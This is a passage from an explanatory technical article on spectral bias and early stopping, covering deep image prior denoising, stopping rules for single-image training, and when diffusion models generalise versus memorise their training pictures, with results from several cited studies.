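The total error is at most 2pσ²/n. With n = 1,000 values and a signal in the p = 17 slowest modes, the network removes at least 96.6% of the noise. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

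The network must also have learned the signal by then, which requires the eigenvalues to drop sharply after mode p. In this example, training stops when the network has fitted 13% of mode 18. To have fitted 99% of mode 17 by that point, it must learn mode 17 about 33 times as fast as mode 18. Under the 1/k² law, the ratio would be only 1.3. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi get the drop by using a sufficiently wide filter.

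To keep the approximation error to 10% of the size of the noisy signal, the theorem also requires the number of channels to be at least 100 million times n, multiplied by a constant that depends on the filter. A numerical check on a more ordinary network, with four layers and 64 channels, gave similar results. The modes with the largest eigenvalues stayed close to slow waves over 3,500 training steps. The modes with smaller eigenvalues contained faster variation but did not look like single waves.

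Heckel and Soltanolkotabi also compared methods on 100 photographs with the same noise added to all three colour channels. The noisy photographs had a ratio of 20.6 decibels.

| Method | Result (decibels) |
|---|---|
| Large network with fixed filters, stopped early | 28.1 |
| Small network with fixed filters, trained almost to the end | 27.8 |
| Deep image prior, stopped early | 25.8 |
| BM3D, a method without a network | 25.5 |

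The small network has about 82,000 parameters for 786,000 pixel values, so it cannot reproduce much of the noise however long it trains. This avoids having to choose when to stop training. But Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* that such a network also reproduces fine textures and complex structures poorly.

### Why a low-pass filter is not the whole explanation

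A low-pass filter blurs edges, but the deep image prior often keeps them sharp. Tachella, Tang and Davies (2020) argue in *The Neural Tangent Link Between CNN Denoisers and Non-Local Filters* that learning low frequencies before high ones can't account for the deep image prior's results, and that the choice of optimiser matters a great deal.

In the fixed kernel of a plain convolutional network whose input is random noise, any two different pixels are equally related, however far apart they are. The kernel therefore has one large eigenvalue, for the average brightness, and all its other eigenvalues are equal. For a picture of 128 × 128 pixels, the network learns the average brightness about 5,500 times as fast as anything else. It learns everything else at the same speed, so early stopping can't separate detail from noise. Networks that shrink and then enlarge the image have a kernel that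 acts as a crude low-pass filter, which still doesn't separate detail from noise well enough.

Experiments on the nine colour photographs agreed with this. The table gives the average result in decibels for two such networks, an autoencoder and the U-Net, which has shortcuts between its shrinking and enlarging halves.

| Input | Optimiser | U-Net | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | gradient descent | 16.5 | 15.0 |
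| random noise | Adam | 28.3 | 29.2 |
| the noisy photograph | gradient descent | 27.1 | 26.8 |
| the noisy photograph | Adam | 28.1 | 29.3 |

The original experiments used Adam and a random input. The same set-up fails with plain gradient descent. Tachella and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the kernel. Adam moves the hidden weights further, and the kernel picks up information about the target image during training.

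If the input is the noisy photograph itself, even a fixed kernel contains this information. It relates two pixels strongly when the patches around them look alike, wherever they are in the picture. Correcting one brick in a wall therefore changes the other bricks too. The network averages the noise over many similar patches, which it can do without blurring the edges between bricks and mortar. As before, the network learns what neighbours have in common, but here the neighbours are patches with similar contents instead of nearby pixels.

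The method still loses detail that doesn't repeat. The autoencoder trained with Adam gave the best result on a picture of a house but did worse than other methods on one of a baboon, whose fur resembles noise.

### Choosing the moment with only one picture

In one of the tests by Arridge and colleagues, the network reconstructed a cross-section of a walnut from X-ray measurements taken at 60 angles. The outline was visible after 100 steps, and finer details followed. The training loss fell throughout, but the reconstruction was best fairly early and then deteriorated. An automatic stopping rule gave a better reconstruction than training to the end, though not as good as the best one during training.

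Arridge and colleagues note that the best number of steps depends on the task, the network, the noise level and the optimiser, so nobody can look it up in advance. They also point out that overfitting occurs without a network. A method from 1951 that adjusts the pixels directly to match the measurements overfits too, and the remedy is again early stopping.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) say in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* that the method's practical value depends on detecting when the network stops learning the picture and starts learning the noise. Because the network trains on a single picture, there are no spare examples for validation. According to Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, the most successful earlier stopping rule was based on how much the output fluctuated from step to step.

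Their own starting point is a second photograph of the same scene with independent noise. The network trains on the first, and the second serves as validation data. The average squared difference between the output and the second photograph is

(squared error against the clean picture) + σ² + (a cross term).

The noise variance σ² is the same at every step, and the cross term, which is the product of the output's error and the second photograph's noise, averages to zero. The deep image prior reached an error of 78 after 1,800 steps. At that error, for a picture with 262,144 pixels and σ = 25, the cross term has a standard deviation of about 0.9, or about 1% of the error. Comparing the output with the second photograph therefore shows clearly when the error begins to rise.

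Huang and colleagues found that validating on a second noisy copy of the same image gives a nearly optimal time to stop training. Usually only one noisy copy is available, so they construct a substitute for the second. Their method beat earlier stopping rules on photographs and medical images without an accurate estimate of the noise level. They also analysed copies that share some of their noise, which misleads the validation because fitting the shared noise lowers the error on both copies.

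### The score

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many small stages. To train one, take a clean picture x, choose a noise level Δ between 0 and 1, and mix in random numbers ξ:

noisy picture = √(1 − Δ) x + √Δ ξ.

The network receives the noisy picture and is trained to predict the noise ξ. Each training step uses a new batch of pictures with new random numbers. To generate a picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and uses the network's predictions to remove a little of it at a time.

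The best possible prediction of ξ is its average over all the clean pictures that could have led to this noisy one. Dividing that average by −√Δ gives the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density of noisy pictures. The score gives the direction in which changing a noisy picture increases its probability density fastest.

The training set contains only some of all possible pictures, so the score that minimizes the training loss differs from the true score. It is called the empirical score, and it treats the training pictures as the only ones that exist. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that a model that learned the empirical score exactly would reproduce training pictures, unless the number of training pictures grew exponentially with the number of pixels.

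A one-dimensional example shows how the two scores differ. Suppose each "picture" is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The true score is very nearly −x, a straight line. Now suppose the training set includes 0.5 and 0.6 but nothing between them. Close to 0.5, the empirical score is (0.5 − x)/0.0001. It falls from 0 at x = 0.5 to about −500 just before 0.55, jumps to about +500, and falls back to 0 at 0.6. The true score only changes from −0.5 to −0.6 over the same interval.

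The empirical score is therefore a steep sawtooth with one tooth for each training example. Averaging over many neighbouring examples cancels the teeth and leaves the slow trend of the true score. Bonnaire and colleagues likewise describe the empirical score as a low-frequency part close to the true score plus a high-frequency part that depends on the dataset. Frequency here means how fast the score changes with its input, not image frequency. A network with spectral bias will learn the shared smooth part first and the sharp part, which encodes individual training pictures, much later.

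### When good pictures appear and when copies do

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets with four million parameters on greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA dataset, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. The number of training pictures n ranged from 128 to 32,768. During training, they regularly generated 10,000 faces, measured how closely the statistics of these faces matched those of real ones, and counted how many were copies. They classed a face as a copy if the nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

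The generated faces reached their best quality after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training pictures, n. Copies of the training pictures began to appear after about 300n steps. With n = 4,096, training can therefore stop anywhere between 100,000 and about 1.2 million steps and give good faces that aren't copies. With n = 32,768, the upper limit is about 9.8 million steps. With fewer than about 333 pictures, the network starts copying before it generates good faces.

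When Bonnaire and colleagues trained on the whole dataset at every step, the time before the network copied pictures grew in proportion to n, the number of pictures in the set. Each picture was seen once per step, so a picture in a larger set had to be seen more often before the network copied it. The results with batches of 512 seem to fit a simpler explanation, that the network copies a picture after a fixed number of views, because 300n steps amount to about 154,000 views of each picture for any n above 512. The runs on the whole dataset do not fit that explanation.

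The time each stage took fell in inverse proportion to the network's width, so the smallest useful training set hardly changed between one and 16 million parameters.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same linear law in larger models. They trained networks with half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. They also trained a text model that fills in masked characters, and fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on a small set of pictures. By the end of training, the CIFAR-10 networks copied training photographs between 1% and 100% of the time, depending on the size of the training set. A network trained on 16,384 photographs made no copies when stopped just before copying began, and its pictures were closer to real ones then than at any other stage of training.

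They also explained why the time to learn the sharp part grows with n. In a kernel, the eigenvalue of a pattern is an average over all the training data. The smooth part of the score involves every picture, so its eigenvalues approach fixed values as n grows. Each tooth of the sharp part involves only the noisy versions of a single picture, which make up 1/n of the data, so its eigenvalue shrinks as 1/n and the time to learn it grows at least as fast as n. The time also grows as the noise level falls. For the kernel of a ReLU network, halving the noise level at least doubles the time. Simulations of networks with one hidden layer matched both predictions, even when the networks' kernels changed during training.

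### Two groups of eigenvalues

*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies how the training procedure itself creates the slow stage. The setup has a fixed set of m noisy copies of each of n pictures, which makes nm training examples. With m = 1, this is ordinary regression with independent label noise. As m grows, it approaches the usual way of training diffusion models, which uses new noise each time a picture is seen.

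For a very wide network and pictures with d pixels, a mode with eigenvalue λ takes about nm/(dλ) time to learn. When each picture has several copies, the relevant eigenvalues fall into two groups.

| Group | Size of eigenvalues | Learning time | What the modes fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | proportional to nm/d | independent of n | the main ways in which pictures vary |
| slow | proportional to m | proportional to n/d | differences between noisy copies of the same picture |

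The slow group doesn't exist when m = 1, because a single noisy copy gives the network only one point near each picture. Several copies, each labeled with its noise, specify how the prediction should change from point to point around the picture. This change is the steep part of the empirical score.

Urfin and colleagues also calculated the error of the fully trained model. In ordinary regression, the bias disappears as the number of examples grows. Here, with more than one copy of each picture, the slow group leaves a bias that stays the same however many pictures there are. Stopping training at the best time removes this bias as the number of pictures grows.

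They tested the two groups on the CelebA faces with the fixed kernel of a convolutional network. With 3,072 pictures and eight copies of each, the kernel has 24,576 modes. They kept only the r largest and started generation from the same random noise that they had mixed into the training pictures. A small r gave blurry faces. Over a wide middle range, the faces were sharp but differed from the training pictures in hairstyle, accessories or apparent gender. With all the modes, every face matched the training picture that had been mixed with the same noise. The number of modes needed for good faces hardly depended on n, but the number at which copying began grew in proportion to n.

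The fast group contained about n eigenvalues, but the theory predicted d. Urfin and colleagues attributed the difference to the structure of natural images, whose pixels vary far more in some combinations than in others.

The final test used a U-Net of ordinary width, whose kernel changes during training. It was trained on 256 faces with eight noisy versions of each, and the share of generated faces that were copies of training faces rose from 0 to 0.86. The kernel's eigenvalues formed two groups at the start and remained in two groups throughout. In a second run, Urfin and colleagues added a penalty as large as the n-th eigenvalue, which strongly damps the slow group and mostly leaves the fast one unchanged. The network made no copies in 10,000 steps, while about half of its output was copies without the penalty. The test loss was no worse with the penalty.

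This is good evidence that the slow modes carry the memorised pictures, because suppressing those modes also suppressed the copying. It is weaker evidence that the penalty would work in practice, because applying it requires tracking the kernel's eigenvalues during training and the experiment used only 256 small pictures.

### Early-stopped models already depend on their training set

A diffusion model can depend on its training pictures without copying them. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained identical networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces, then generated pictures from the same random numbers with each. The pictures from different networks became more alike early in training, but began to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum. Near the minimum, some generated faces resembled the closest training picture,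 though the share that met the usual definition of a copy stayed below 0.1%.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues call this stage biased generalisation. The model is still getting better at denoising new images, but it also favours images close to those it trained on.

Something similar happens in the example with 1,000 thermometers and a weak wave at frequency 40. The excess error is lowest at t = 65, when more than half of it comes from noise that the network has already fitted. The mean squared difference between two networks trained on separate sets of readings would be 0.012 at t = 10 and 0.032 at t = 65. Until t = 65, learning the signal reduces the error more than fitting noise increases it, so total error falls even as the networks' predictions become more different.

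Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a diffusion model on sequences of 16 symbols, generated from a tree of random rules with four levels. A known algorithm computes the best possible prediction for such data exactly. The network learned the rules that link nearby symbols first, and those that link distant ones later. With 12,000 training sequences, it had enough data to learn all but the top level accurately. It then learned a biased version of the top level that depended on the particular sequences in its training set. This was still better than ignoring the top level, so the test loss kept falling. The biased stage was longer with 5,000 sequences and negligible with 70,000.

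In another test on these sequences, they added noise to a sequence and had the model remove it. A model whose training stopped at the minimum test loss was more likely to recover a sequence from its training set than a new one. A model whose training stopped when the bias was smallest recovered both equally often.

Favero and colleagues had reached a different conclusion from a similar experiment. Their two networks, trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces, generated nearly identical pictures until copying began. Their larger training sets may explain part of the difference, since the bias shrinks with more data. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also averaged over 15 networks, which makes a small early divergence easier to detect. They warn that stopping training at the minimum of the test loss may not be enough where privacy is critical. They have not tested large models or proposed a remedy.

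### How this noise differs from errors in labels

The deep image prior fits a network to a photograph that contains noise from the camera. Nobody knows the exact value of this noise, and it stays the same at every training step, so the network eventually fits it. The person who trains a diffusion model adds the noise on purpose and uses its exact value as the label. They also add new noise each time an image is used, so the network can't memorise any particular draw.

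Only the training pictures stay the same from one visit to the next, and the network eventually memorises them. Repetition therefore has opposite effects in the two problems. Reading each thermometer twice would halve the variance of its error, whereas adding noise to the same picture many times lets the network learn more and more precisely where that picture is.

If the training pictures were the only possible ones, a slightly noisy version of one would almost always be much closer to its original than to any other, so subtracting the original would give the noise almost exactly. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) prove that the remaining uncertainty about the noise shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels. Relative to the empirical score, the labels therefore contain practically no errors. Early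 stopping usually helps by keeping a network from fitting errors in the labels, but here it helps because the exact solution, the empirical score, is the wrong function.

For the same reason, harmless interpolation doesn't carry over to diffusion models. In regression, a curve can pass through every noisy reading and confine the errors to narrow spikes. Favero and colleagues point out that the difference between the empirical and true scores is structured and extends over all possible noisy images, so a model that converges to the empirical score necessarily memorises.

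Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues also show that a model can reach almost zero training loss long before it starts copying its training pictures. They analysed a model with a fixed kernel, trained on about as many pictures as each picture has pixels. The model first learns how the pixels vary together, and its test error reaches a minimum. It then fits the training data with narrow bumps around each picture, which drive the training loss towards zero. Away from the bumps, it loses what it had learned and predicts as if its input were pure noise. Generation almost never comes near a bump, so the model produces neither new faces nor copies. It starts to reproduce its training pictures only after a training time that grows faster than any power of the number of pixels.

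Bonnaire and colleagues also found that the test loss began to rise some time before the first copies of training images appeared, but in their U-Nets both times grew only in proportion to n. The kernel theory covers a much more limited model. Even when training stops at the best time, the fixed kernel can reproduce only the mean and pairwise correlations of the pixels, which is far too little to generate a face.
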